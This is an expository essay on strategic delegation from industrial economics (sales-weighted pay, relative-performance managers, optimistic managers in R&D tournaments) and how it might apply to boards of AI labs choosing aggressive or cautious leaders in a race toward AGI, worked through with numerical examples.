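# Choosing aggressive or cautious leaders for strategic effect in AI races

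## Owners, leaders and the race between AI labs

Strategic delegation means giving a decision to someone whose goals differ from one's own in order to change how rivals behave. Economists developed the theory mainly for ordinary companies, where shareholders appoint a manager and competing firms adjust once they see who is in charge. AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, have a similar structure, in which a board, a trust or a controlling shareholder appoints a leader who decides how fast to go. Unlike ordinary competition, though, a careless race between labs could end in a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner.

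In a hypothetical race, two labs of about equal strength each have a board that must appoint a chief executive. Each board has two candidates, one with a record of releasing products early and keeping safety tests short, and one with a record of holding releases back until the tests are finished. Both boards would prefer a pace somewhere in between. If there were no rival, either board would look for a third candidate who shared its view. The rival makes the choice harder, because the other lab's leaders will plan around whoever gets the job, and its board is reasoning the same way about its own candidates. The fast candidate might convince the other lab's leaders that they can't win, so that they ease off, or might frighten them into going faster. The cautious candidate might allow both labs to slow down, or might just give away the lead.

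The owner here is whoever can appoint and remove the lab's leader, and the leader sets the lab's speed and safety effort. An aggressive leader chooses more speed than the owner would in the same position, and a cautious leader chooses less. A leader who chooses a very high speed is therefore not aggressive in this sense if the owner would choose the same speed.

### What a race model leaves out

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of this kind of competition. Each lab divides its limited staff, money and computing power between speed and safety. More speed raises a lab's chance of being first to a very valuable system, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe. This is a shared hazard, because the risk one lab creates falls on every lab. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early race model, gives each team a score equal to its capability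 minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

In a later model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that governments guide what their firms do.

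All of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with one set of goals. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) note in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* that, in standard introductions to the economics of competition, the only notable exceptions are models of an owner and the person the owner employs. The assumption is harmless if the leader and the owner have exactly the same goals. If their goals differ, the owner picks a leader and judges the final result by the owner's goals. The leader then picks a speed by the leader's own goals, and the rival has to deal with the leader. An owner may therefore be able to change a rival's behaviour through the choice of leader alone, with the same technology and budget.

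(A board isn't really one mind either. Csaszar and Eklund give the example of two people who each have an even chance of approving a project. If both must agree, they approve it only a quarter of the time. If one yes were enough, the figure would be three quarters. The voting rule alone can make a board more cautious or more daring than its members. The basic theory of delegation ignores this and gives the owner a single settled goal.)

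Nobody appears to have published a model of an AI race in which owners choose leaders to influence a rival. In the closest work, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played companies in a race, and the researchers varied how the instructions described each company's executive. Some executives believed that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and others that firms do better only at each other's expense. In races with three to five companies, the link between a company's position and its risky play changed with these descriptions and with the language model playing. But the researchers assigned the executives, so no owner chose one to influence a rival, and the risk of a setback fell only on the winning company.

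### Best responses and commitment

The theory of delegation needs a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others are doing. A shopper choosing between two tills, for instance, joins the one with the shorter queue. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so nobody can gain by changing alone. British drivers all keep to the left, and none would do better by switching. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. When a whole concert audience stands up to see over the people in front, they see no better than if all had stayed seated, yet nobody would gain by sitting down alone.

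A reaction curve gives one player's best response to each possible choice by the other. For example, a café owner's reaction curve gives the best closing time for each closing time of the café across the road. A Nash equilibrium is a point where the two players' curves cross.

Dixon (2007), in *Oligopoly Theory Made Simple*, sets out a market that is easy to put numbers on. Two firms make the same product. Say the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm's best response works out as half of what remains when the rival's output is subtracted from 60:

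$$x_1 = \frac{60 - x_2}{2}$$

The curves cross where both firms make 20 units. The price is then 60 and each firm earns 400.

Now suppose firm 1 could fix its output at 30 before firm 2 chose. Firm 2's best response would be 15, the price would fall to 55, and firm 1 would earn 450 while firm 2 earned 225. Firm 1 would prefer this outcome, but it can't get it just by announcing an output of 30. If firm 2 did cut back to 15, firm 1's best response would be 22.5, which would earn it about 506. Firm 2's managers can work this out too, so they have no reason to believe the announcement.

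Firm 1 lacks a commitment, which is a step that fixes one's later behaviour and that rivals can see and believe. For example, a couple who have paid a non-refundable deposit on a wedding venue can hardly argue with their relatives about the date, though they can still argue about the guest list.

Economists study commitments with two-stage games. In the first stage, players make lasting choices, and in the second, they compete with those choices in place. For example, a pizzeria might buy its ovens in spring and compete on price in summer. To solve such a game, economists first work out how the second stage would go after each possible first move, then compare the first moves. This method rules out empty threats because it assumes that players will act in their own interest when the second stage comes.

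Dixon discusses two first moves of this kind, investing in equipment and choosing a manager, and the second is the relevant one here. An owner who cares only about profit can't credibly promise to make 30 units, but a manager who enjoys large sales for their own sake may want to make 30, and the rival has good reason to believe it. Several economists derived exact results from this observation in the 1980s. For AI labs, the owners would choose leaders in the first stage. In the second stage, the race, the leaders would choose speed and safety, knowing whom they face.

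### Whether the rival backs off

The direction in which the reaction curves slope matters a great deal. Two players' choices are strategic substitutes if each does less when the other does more. For example, the more one flatmate cleans, the less the other does. The same happens in the output game above, where firm 2 cuts its output from 20 units to 15 when firm 1 raises its own from 20 to 30. Choices are strategic complements if each player does more when the other does more, as when guests at a party talk louder because everyone else is.

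Prices are often complements, meaning that if one shop charges more, the shop next door can too. Dixon explains that firms competing on price therefore gain from a manager who holds back and lets prices rise, whereas firms competing on output gain from one who pushes hard. Dixon suggests that a lazy manager might suit a firm that competes on price.

In a typical race model, each owner wants the other lab to slow down, because the other lab's speed reduces the owner's chance of winning and adds to the shared hazard. If the labs' speeds are substitutes, appointing an aggressive leader can slow the rival down. If they are complements, an aggressive leader makes the rival go faster, and a cautious leader slows it down. So the two boards in the opening example can't choose well until they know which case they are in.

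There is some support for the view that labs' choices are strategic complements, meaning that caution or aggression by one lab encourages the same in its rivals. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants became more likely to take the unsafe option after their competitor had taken it, though this finding comes from exploratory analysis. A board could not predict from either result how a particular rival would react to a particular chief executive.

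### Schelling's irrational agents

In 1960, well before economists modeled delegation in firms, the economist Thomas Schelling described it as a form of commitment. He observed that it may be "rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents". A business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency, for example, is no longer available to hear its debtors' pleas. A government can leave the decision to retaliate to an ally whose resolve is less in doubt than its own.

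Schelling also gave a small numerical example. A rival first picks left or right. Then the owner, or an agent acting in the owner's place, picks up or down. Each cell shows the payoffs to the rival, the owner and the agent.

| | Rival picks left | Rival picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Reply: up | owner 5, rival 3, agent 2 | owner 0, rival 2, agent 1 |
| Reply: down | owner 0, rival 4, agent 1 | owner 1, rival 5, agent 0 |

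Suppose first that the owner replies to the rival's move. If the rival picks left, the owner picks up and gets 5 rather than 0. If the rival picks right, the owner picks down and gets 1 rather than 0. The rival anticipates this, expects 3 from left and 5 from right, and picks right, so the owner gets 1.

If the agent makes the reply, it does better by playing up in both columns. The rival therefore expects 3 from left and only 2 from right, so it picks left and the owner gets 5. Even if the owner has to pay the agent's 2, the owner keeps 3, which is still more than 1.

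The agent in this example is rational but has different payoffs from the owner. The difference that helps the owner is in the right-hand column, where the agent would choose up and leave the owner one unit worse off. Expecting this, the rival avoids picking right. But the appointment works only if the owner can't take the decision back. If the owner could still step in after the rival picked right, the owner would choose down. A rival who expects this will pick right, and the appointment achieves nothing. A board that can dismiss its chief executive overnight has much the same problem.

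### The ordinary agency problem

Most writing about owners and managers treats a difference in their goals as a problem. In *Agency Theory*, Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) define the theory as an explanation of how contracts, incentives and monitoring align the interests of principals (those who delegate) and agents (those who act for them) when their goals differ and one side knows more than the other. For example, a board that wants thorough testing might appoint a leader who promises it but then cuts the tests short to meet a launch date, because a successful launch would make the leader famous. The board may find out late. Its losses and its spending on supervision are agency costs.

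The usual advice is to delegate only to people who want roughly what the owner wants. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in management decisions, reviews the research behind this advice and adds that qualities such as prudence and safety margins are hard to measure or write into a contract. The owner of an AI lab who wants caution can therefore easily fail to get it.

In strategic delegation, the owner picks a leader because the leader's goals differ from the owner's. Dixon notes that the shareholders of a monopoly may well want a manager who maximises profit, while shareholders whose firm faces a few strong rivals can earn more under a manager who doesn't. One way to tell strategic delegation from an ordinary agency problem is to ask whether the owner would still want the difference in goals if no rival could see it. In Schelling's example, the owner would not. A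 rival who didn't know about the agent would pick right as before, the agent would reply with up, and the owner would get 0 instead of 1, so the hidden difference would just be an agency cost.

In practice the two problems are hard to separate. Economists distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Agency theorists worry about leaders who hold more real authority than their boards intended. Strategic delegation requires real authority, since rivals have no reason to adjust to a leader whom the board regularly overrules. But the leader can also use that authority for purposes the board never intended. If a lab's leader clearly wants to move faster than its board does, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the board planned the difference, misjudged the candidate or lost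 control.

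## Why profit-seeking owners hire managers who do not maximise profit

An owner who gives the manager a goal other than profit can gain as much as if the firm had fixed its output before its rival chose. The economist John Vickers published one version of this result in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) cover both firms that compete on quantity and firms that compete on price. The owners in these models care only about profit, so any gap between their goals and their managers' goals is deliberate.

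The game has two stages. In the first, the owners simultaneously choose their managers' pay rules. In the second, the managers learn both rules, see the state of the market, and choose how much to produce. Fershtman and Judd think it reasonable to assume that managers know each other's pay rules, because contracts rarely change and repeated competition would reveal them.

### A manager who discounts costs

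Fershtman and Judd let each owner put a weight α (alpha) on profit and the remaining weight on sales, meaning revenue. The manager then tries to maximise

$$O = \alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{sales}$$

The manager cares only about profit when α is 1 and only about revenue when α is 0. The manager's pay is a fixed sum plus a share of O. The owner sets the fixed sum so that total pay matches what the manager could earn elsewhere. Changing α therefore doesn't change the cost of hiring, and the owner can pick whichever α brings in the most profit.

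Profit is revenue minus cost. Revenue therefore counts in full in the manager's goal, while cost counts only at the weight α. If p is the price, c the cost of a unit and q the firm's output, the goal becomes

$$O = (p - \alpha c)\,q$$

The manager behaves as if each unit cost αc instead of c. For example, a bakery manager with α = 1/2 would treat a loaf that costs £2 to make as if it cost £1, and so would bake more loaves.

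Suppose that the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output and that each unit costs 20. Manager 1's best response to firm 2's output is

$$q_1 = \frac{100 - 20\alpha_1 - q_2}{2}$$

If both managers care only about profit, each firm makes 26.7 units, the price is 46.7 and each firm earns 711.

Now let owner 1 lower α₁. Manager 1 wants to make more at every level of firm 2's output, so firm 1's reaction curve moves outward without changing its slope. Manager 2's curve stays where it was, but manager 2 now expects a bigger rival and cuts back. The new crossing point is

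$$q_1 = \frac{100 - 40\alpha_1 + 20\alpha_2}{3}, \qquad p = \frac{100 + 20\alpha_1 + 20\alpha_2}{3}$$

If owner 2 keeps a profit-maximising manager (α₂ = 1), these formulas give firm 1 a profit of

$$\pi_1 = 800 - \frac{800}{9}\alpha_1^2$$

Firm 1's profit is 711 when α₁ is 1 and peaks at 800 when α₁ is 0. The best weight is exactly zero only by coincidence of these numbers. Firm 1 then makes 40 units, firm 2 makes 20, the price is 40, and firm 2 earns only 400. Firm 1 would have got the same result by fixing its output first.

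Manager 1 makes more than the owner would choose once firm 2 has settled on 20 units. At that point, firm 1 would earn 900 by making only 30. But if manager 2 had expected firm 1 to make 30, firm 2 would have made 25. The owner therefore gains from hiring a manager who won't cut output to 30, even when doing so would raise profit.

The Dutch East India Company may be a historical case of this. Irwin (1991), in *Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy*, argues that the company's charter gave its managers reasons to depart from maximising profit, and that this gave it an advantage over its English rival. The trade around 1620 was fairly close to the model. The two companies sold the same goods, mainly pepper, no other merchants could legally enter, and each company had to decide how many ships to bring home before it could know the other's number. From 1615 to 1625 the Dutch brought back 65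 ships and the English 35. Irwin fitted a two-firm model to data on the pepper trade in 1622 and found that the managers' incentives earned the Dutch more than maximising profit would have.

The extra profit is an estimate from the model, though, not a figure from the company's books. The Dutch also seized English ships, built forts and sought exclusive contracts with the spice-growing regions. Irwin himself attributes the company's eventual dominance to territorial control. The pay scheme may well have helped, but it's hard to say how much.

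### When both owners delegate

Owner 2 doesn't have to accept a profit of 400. If α₁ is 0, owner 2 does best with an α₂ of 0.25, which raises firm 2's profit to 450 and cuts firm 1's from 800 to 525. Owner 1 would then want to adjust α₁ in turn. In general, owner 1's best choice is

$$\alpha_1 = 0.25 - \frac{\alpha_2}{4}$$

and the same formula holds for owner 2 with the labels swapped. Both conditions hold only when each α is 0.2. This is the incentive equilibrium, Fershtman and Judd's name for the outcome when each owner has picked the best pay rule given the other's and the managers then compete.

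| | α of each firm | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner delegates strategically | 1 and 1 | 26.7 and 26.7 | 46.7 | 711 and 711 |
| Only owner 1 does | 0 and 1 | 40 and 20 | 40 | 800 and 400 |
| Both do | 0.2 and 0.2 | 32 and 32 | 36 | 512 and 512 |

Vickers's version of the model leads to the same result. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) describes Vickers's manager as maximising profit plus a weight times the quantity sold. When costs are certain, an α of 0.2 is equivalent to a weight of 16 on each unit, and both make the manager act as if a unit cost 4.

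The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Suppose each owner can hire either a profit-maximiser or a sales-minded manager with α at 0.2. If the other owner hires a profit-maximiser, a sales-minded manager earns the owner 796 and a profit-maximiser earns 711. If the other owner hires a sales-minded manager, the figures are 512 and 455. Each owner therefore hires the sales-minded manager, and each earns 199 less than if both had hired profit-maximisers.

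Buyers gain, getting 64 units instead of 53 and paying 36 per unit instead of 46.7. Their surplus, the gap between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 1,422 to 2,048, an increase larger than the 398 that the two owners lose between them. This result may not carry over to an AI race, because extra speed there adds to a shared hazard, and the people who would benefit from getting the technology sooner also bear that risk.

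The dilemma also depends on the firms being fairly equal. If firm 2's unit cost is 40 and firm 1's is still 20, ordinary competition earns firm 1 about 1,111 and firm 2 about 178. When both owners delegate, Fershtman and Judd's formulas for unequal costs give equilibrium profits of 1,152 and 32. The stronger firm earns slightly more than under ordinary competition, and the weaker one loses most of its profit. Firm 1's α is now −0.2, so its owner penalises the manager for profit at the margin. Fershtman and Judd note that this can happen when a firm's costs are low enough.

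### Price competition

When firms compete on price, owners want managers who hold back. Suppose that two firms sell similar but not identical products, that each unit costs 2, and that firm i sells

$$q_i = 10 - 2p_i + p_j$$

A firm loses two sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains one for each unit that its rival adds. With the same kind of pay rule as before, manager 1's best response is

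$$p_1 = \frac{10 + 4\alpha_1 + p_2}{4}$$

The plus sign in front of p₂ means that each manager charges more when the other does. If both care only about profit, each charges 4.67 and earns 14.2.

Raising α₁, the weight on profit, above 1 makes manager 1 charge more, because the weight on sales becomes negative and the manager treats each unit as costing more than it does. Manager 2 sees that firm 1 will charge more and raises firm 2's price by a quarter as much, which brings some customers back to firm 1.

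In the incentive equilibrium, α is about 1.18 for both managers. They act as if a unit cost 2.36, the price rises to 4.91 and each firm earns 14.8. This time both owners gain and buyers lose. Both the price and the profits are still below those of a cartel, in which each firm would charge 6 and earn 16. Sklivas describes the contrast similarly, saying that delegation moves quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

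An owner who acts alone gains little. If only owner 1 hires a cautious manager, firm 1's profit rises from 14.22 to 14.29 at best. Most of the benefit goes to firm 2, whose owner has done nothing. Firm 2 earns 14.73, because it can charge less than firm 1 and still charge more than before. Under quantity competition, by contrast, the owner who acted alone gained 89 and the rival lost 311.

### The slope of the rival's reaction curve

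In both markets, the rival's reaction determines whether an owner gains from moving a manager's goal slightly away from profit. When a manager is maximising profit, a small change in the goal costs the owner almost nothing directly, because profit barely changes near its peak. In the quantity example, lowering α₁ from 1 to 0.9 would lower firm 1's profit by only about 1 if firm 2 didn't react. But firm 2 cuts its output from 26.7 to 26, and firm 1's profit rises by 17 overall.

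Write x₁ and x₂ for the two firms' choices, whether these are outputs or prices, and π₁ for firm 1's profit. For a small increase in x₁, the gain that comes through the rival's reaction is

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial x_2} \times \frac{dx_2}{dx_1}$$

The left-hand factor is the effect of the rival's choice on the owner's profit, and the right-hand factor is the slope of the rival's reaction curve. If their product is positive, the owner wants a manager who will choose a higher x₁ than the owner would, and if it is negative, a lower one. When firms compete on output, a rival's extra output hurts the owner and the reaction curve slopes down, so the product is positive and the owner wants a manager who will produce more. When they compete on price, a rival's higher price helps the owner and the curve slopes up, so the product is again positive and the owner wants a manager who will set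 a higher price, which means a less aggressive one.

By the same rule, an aggressive leader helps in a race only if the rival slows down in response. The further the leader's goals are from the owner's, the more the owner loses directly, so the owner widens the gap only until that loss begins to outweigh the benefit of the rival's response.

The rule also applies beyond managers. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer studied firms whose actions in one market change their costs in another. Aggression in the first market can help or hurt a firm in the second, depending partly on whether the competitors' products are strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Governments face a similar choice in trade policy. Irwin recounts that Brander and Spencer found an export subsidy could benefit a country whose firm competes with a foreign one on quantity, whereas Eaton and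 Grossman found that an export tax is best if the firms compete on price.

Two owners in the same market may want opposite kinds of manager. Fershtman and Judd imagine that firm 1 sets a price while firm 2, for technical reasons, fixes a quantity. Owner 1 would want an aggressive manager, to make firm 2 produce less. Owner 2 might want a restrained one, to encourage firm 1 to keep its price high. They also mention that an owner could hire someone who is already aggressive or restrained, instead of using a contract to make a manager behave that way.

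### Where the result weakens

The distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. Fershtman and Judd prove that α approaches 1, since a firm in a crowded market can't afford to do anything but maximise profit. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so the distortion belongs to markets with a few firms. With the demand and costs of the quantity example and n identical firms, the weight in the incentive equilibrium is

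$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{4(n-1)}{n^2+1}$$

This gives 0.2 for both two and three firms, 0.38 for five, 0.64 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Owners can lose more even when the distortion stays the same. With three firms, delegation cuts each firm's profit from 400 to 192, a loss of 52%, compared with 28% for two. If a similar pattern held in an AI race, adding a third leading lab would not discourage owners from delegating strategically.

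Uncertainty about costs also leads owners to put more weight on profit. A manager with a low α gives costs too little weight, which reduces profit when costs turn out high. Suppose each firm's unit cost will be 10 or 30 with equal probability, and the owners must write the contracts before they find out which. Fershtman and Judd's formula then gives an α of about 0.42 if the two firms' costs are independent, and 0.40 if they always move together. Correlation increases the distortion, as their abstract states, but in this example its effect is much smaller than that of the uncertainty. Uncertainty about how high demand will be doesn't change α, because only average demand enters the formula.

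A more awkward problem is that owners could write contracts that order their managers to make a certain quantity. If owner 1 orders 26.7 units, nothing owner 2 does will change firm 1's output, so owner 2 can do no better than order 26.7 as well. Without uncertainty, such contracts make the ordinary outcome an equilibrium alongside the incentive equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd expect owners to settle on the ordinary one, since both earn 711 there instead of 512. Their result therefore depends on uncertainty, because an owner who can't foresee the market wants a manager who can respond to it. The problem is smaller under price competition, since both owners prefer the incentive equilibrium.

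The models also give owners a lot of power over managers. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let owners and managers bargain over the contract. Depending on how the bargaining works and how similar the products are, owners may end up with profit-maximising managers, which removes the prisoner's dilemma. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, goes further and treats managers as setting the firm's objectives under the board's oversight. Brady agrees with earlier critics that a precise mixture of sales and profit is hard to put into practice.

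That last criticism seems fair about exact weights, since no board is likely to calculate that its manager should put a weight of 0.2 on profit. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact weight. In the quantity example, an owner who moves alone earns more than 711 with any α₁ from 0 up to just below 1.

### Pay tied to the rival's profit

The contrast between price and quantity competition depends on what the owners can reward. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) let each owner put a weight on the rival firm's profit, instead of on sales, when rewarding the manager. The manager then wants to raise the rival's profit if the weight is positive and reduce it if the weight is negative. Miller and Pazgal show that with linear demand and a constant unit cost, prices and quantities end up the same whether the managers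 compete on price or quantity.

The demand in the price example can also illustrate competition on quantity if the managers choose outputs and let prices adjust.

| What the managers maximise | If they set prices | If they set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Their own firm's profit | price 4.67, profit 14.2 | price 5.20, profit 15.4 |
| A mix of their own firm's profit and sales | price 4.91, profit 14.8 | price 4.95, profit 14.9 |
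| Their own firm's profit plus a weight on the rival's | price 5.00, profit 15.0 | price 5.00, profit 15.0 |

Without delegation, firms compete more fiercely when they set prices than when they set quantities. A firm that cuts its price wins many customers if the rival's price stays fixed. If the rival is instead committed to selling a fixed quantity, the rival's price must fall too, and the cut wins fewer customers. Owners therefore make managers who set prices less aggressive and those who set quantities more aggressive. The best weight for a manager to put on the rival's profit is one third when managers set prices and −0.2 when they set quantities, and managers end up behaving the same way in both cases.

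By putting the right weight on the rival's profit in a manager's incentives, an owner can reproduce in one kind of competition the behaviour that the other kind would have produced. This works because changing that weight tilts the manager's reaction curve. A reward for sales can't quite do the same, because changing α moves the curve in or out without changing its slope.

Fershtman and Judd had considered pay that depends on a rival's profit but left it out. A firm knows much less about its rival's profit than about its own, and they suspected that rewarding a manager for a competitor's success could be illegal because it would help the firms collude.

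Miller and Pazgal also show that if owners can choose both the slope and the position of their managers' reaction curves, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including any combination of positive prices and quantities that fits the demand. In the example market, both firms could charge the cartel price of 6 and earn 16, or charge 3 and earn 7. The theory gives a definite answer only when something limits the kinds of manager an owner can have. A board choosing a chief executive is limited to the people who might take the job.

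## Choosing a person instead of a pay contract in research races

A board that can't write the pay contract it wants may be able to hire someone who already behaves as if under that contract. Miller and Pazgal (2002), in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*, study owners who choose among managers with different attitudes to the rival firm's success. A manager of type φ (phi) tries to maximise

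$$U = \text{own firm's profit} - \varphi \times \text{rival firm's profit}$$

A manager with a positive φ dislikes seeing the rival do well, and one with a negative φ wants the rival to prosper. This preference is part of the manager's personality, and pay doesn't depend on performance. The rival's manager learns of the preference before they compete, perhaps through social contact that the model leaves out.

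Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. If both managers care only about their own firm's profit, each firm earns 1/9. If owner 2 hires a manager who maximises the difference between the two firms' profits (φ = 1), firm 2 produces 1/2 and firm 1 cuts its output to 1/4. Firm 2 then earns 1/8 and firm 1 earns 1/16, just as if firm 2 had fixed its output first. But if both owners hire managers like this, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. In the equilibrium where both owners choose the same type, φ is 1/3 and each firm earns 3/32, slightly less than 1/9.

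A false belief can have the same effect as a competitive temperament. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) compares a manager who wrongly thinks the rival's product is a poor substitute with a clear-sighted manager whose pay falls when the rival's profit rises. For any such misjudgement, some weight on the rival's profit leads the clear-sighted manager to choose the same output, so the rival's manager has no reason to care which of the two is in charge.

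Choosing the right person can also achieve things that a pay contract can't. Miller and Pazgal point out that even where competition law bars firms from paying managers for a rival's profits, a firm can still hire someone who believes that "a healthy industry is essential to a healthy firm". Similarly, the board of an AI lab could hardly give its chief executive a bonus when a competitor does well, but it could appoint someone known to want every lab to succeed safely. A manager's outlook can also replace some incentive pay. Gervais, Heaton and Odean find that overconfidence commits managers to put effort into learning about projects, and that firms can offer moderately overconfident managers pay that depends less on results.

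### Optimism before quantity competition

In a research race, firms spend money before they know what it will earn, so a manager's beliefs matter as much as the manager's preferences. Englmaier (2010), in *Managerial optimism and investment choice*, models two firms that invest in cutting production costs before competing on quantity, and finds that both owners want over-optimistic managers.

Research that lowers unit cost saves money on every unit sold, so a manager who expects a better market wants to do more of it. The rival then faces a competitor with lower costs and expects to sell less, so it has less to gain from its own research.

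The following numbers, which are not Englmaier's, illustrate this mechanism. The price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, each unit costs 40 to make, and a firm can spend 1.2x² on research to cut its unit cost by x. An optimistic manager overestimates the product's future profit but sets output correctly once the research is over. Each owner who hires an optimist picks the most profitable degree of optimism.

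| | Cut in each firm's unit cost | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers have accurate beliefs | 13.6 and 13.6 | 379 and 379 |
| Manager 1 overestimates profit by 15% | 17.5 and 12.5 | 389 and 318 |
| Both managers overestimate profit by 20% | 17.1 and 17.1 | 309 and 309 |

If only owner 1 hires an optimist, owner 1 gains just 10, while firm 2 loses 61. If both owners hire optimists, each loses 70. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as with sales-based pay, except that the owners now waste money on research instead of overproducing.

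### Optimism in a winner-take-all tournament

Optimism has the opposite effect on research if it makes managers think they are already winning. Englmaier (2010), in *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, models two firms with identical products that do research and then compete on price. The firm with the lower unit cost takes the whole market and earns the difference between the two costs on each unit. Cost depends on both research and luck. The managers also have personal reasons to want to win, perhaps a promotion.

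Each over-optimistic manager believes that the firm has a head start of k, when in fact it has none. Extra research is worth most to a manager when it's most likely to change who wins, which is when the contest looks even. Englmaier's formula for the cut in unit cost that each manager aims for is

$$\theta = h(k) \times B$$

B is what winning is worth to the manager, adjusted for the cost of research. The term h(k) is how much a small extra cut in cost seems to raise the chance of winning. h(k) is highest when k is zero and falls as the imagined lead grows.

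Suppose there are 100 customers, luck can raise or lower each firm's unit cost by up to £1, and winning is worth £200 to the manager. Cutting unit cost by θ pounds costs £50 × θ². In a contest that looks even, cutting another penny adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth £1 to the manager. The manager therefore keeps cutting until another penny would cost about £1 to remove, which happens when the total cut reaches £1. If the manager imagines a head start of £1, the same penny seems to add only a quarter of a point, and the manager stops at 50p.

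When both managers try equally hard, chance decides the winner, so each firm can expect to earn about £33 from the market however hard they try. Managers with accurate beliefs each spend £50 on research, and each firm loses £17. Managers who each wrongly believe they have a £1 lead spend £12.50 each, and each firm makes £21. Englmaier says the firms have escaped the "rat race", and that the result resembles collusion although nobody has colluded.

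Overconfident managers shouldn't be hard to find. Englmaier cites a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their business's chance of survival above 70%, and a third were certain it would survive. About three quarters of new ventures failed within five years.

The model depends on the strong assumption that each manager believes in a lead that doesn't exist and also believes that the other manager agrees about it. Englmaier admits that this conflicts with Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree.

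The assumption also means that each manager's effort depends only on that manager's own imagined lead, so manager 2 doesn't react when owner 1 hires an optimist. In the example, if only owner 1 hires an optimist, manager 2 still cuts costs by £1, but firm 1 goes from losing £17 to making about £2. Owner 1 would gain just as much if nobody at firm 2 knew about the appointment. Owners in charge of their own research would also choose a cut of 50p if they expected the other firm to do the same. Optimism in this model mainly corrects a manager who is too keen to win, so the appointment is closer to a solution to an ordinary agency problem than to the commitment Englmaier describes.

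It's also unclear why the owner needs an optimist rather than a pessimist. Englmaier concludes that owners always choose an optimist, but a manager who thought the firm was £1 behind would also see an uneven contest and stop at 50p, so the owner's profit would be the same.

How much optimism owners want depends on how far luck can move costs. If it can move them by £2 either way, managers with accurate beliefs already stop at 50p, so owners want no optimism. The best imagined lead is 75p when luck can move costs by £1.50, rises to £1 when luck can move them by £1, and falls back to 75p when luck can move them by 50p. Englmaier attributes the fall to the danger of having a complacent manager when a little more research would almost certainly win the market. The formula suggests a simpler reason, that managers need less optimism to relax when luck can't overturn a small lead.

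### Beliefs that change the rival's own calculation

Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, find that owners want aggressive managers under both quantity and price competition, unlike in the 1987 models. Managers in their model differ in how large they think the market is. An aggressive manager is one who overestimates the market and produces too much under quantity competition, or one who underestimates it and charges too little under price competition.

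The difference from 1987 comes from what each manager believes about the other firm's product. *Biased-Manager Hiring in a Market with Network Externalities and Product Compatibility* (2025) sets out the demand that each manager perceives in this kind of model. In the earlier price example, where each unit costs 2 and firm i sells 10 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ, the same approach makes manager 2 expect sales of

$$\hat q_2 = 2k_2 - k_1 - 2p_2 + p_1$$

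Here k₁ is what manager 1 thinks the keenest customer would pay for product 1, and k₂ is manager 2's figure for product 2. The true figure for both is 10. The −k₁ term is important because it means that if manager 1 has a low opinion of product 1, manager 2 accepts that opinion and expects more customers for product 2.

Suppose owner 1 hires a pessimist who believes k₁ is 9.64. Firm 1's price falls from 4.67 to 4.50, but firm 2's price rises to 4.71 because manager 2 now thinks product 2 faces a weaker competitor. Firm 1's profit rises from 14.22 to 14.29, and firm 2's falls to 13.77. When both owners choose pessimists, each firm charges 4.43 and earns 13.55, so price competition also produces a prisoner's dilemma.

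In the 1987 models, a pay rule shifts only the reaction curve of the manager who receives it. If manager 2 judged product 1 correctly here, firm 2 would lower its price in response to firm 1's lower price, and owner 1 would regret hiring a pessimist. Choi (2025), in *Biased Managers and Endogenous Delegation*, replaces the unusual belief with a more common one under price competition, and finds that owners gain from overconfident managers who restrict output. Only one of the two firms delegates in equilibrium.

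*CEO Bias and Product Substitutability in Oligopoly Games* (Schroeder, Tremblay and Tremblay, 2022) generalizes this point. A biased manager may move a rival along its existing reaction curve or shift the curve itself. If the curve shifts, the owner can't tell from its slope alone which bias is useful. In the paper's examples without such a shift, owners want managers who underestimate how easily customers could switch to the rival's product. A manager who makes that mistake is aggressive under quantity competition, because he produces more, but gentle under price competition, because he charges more.

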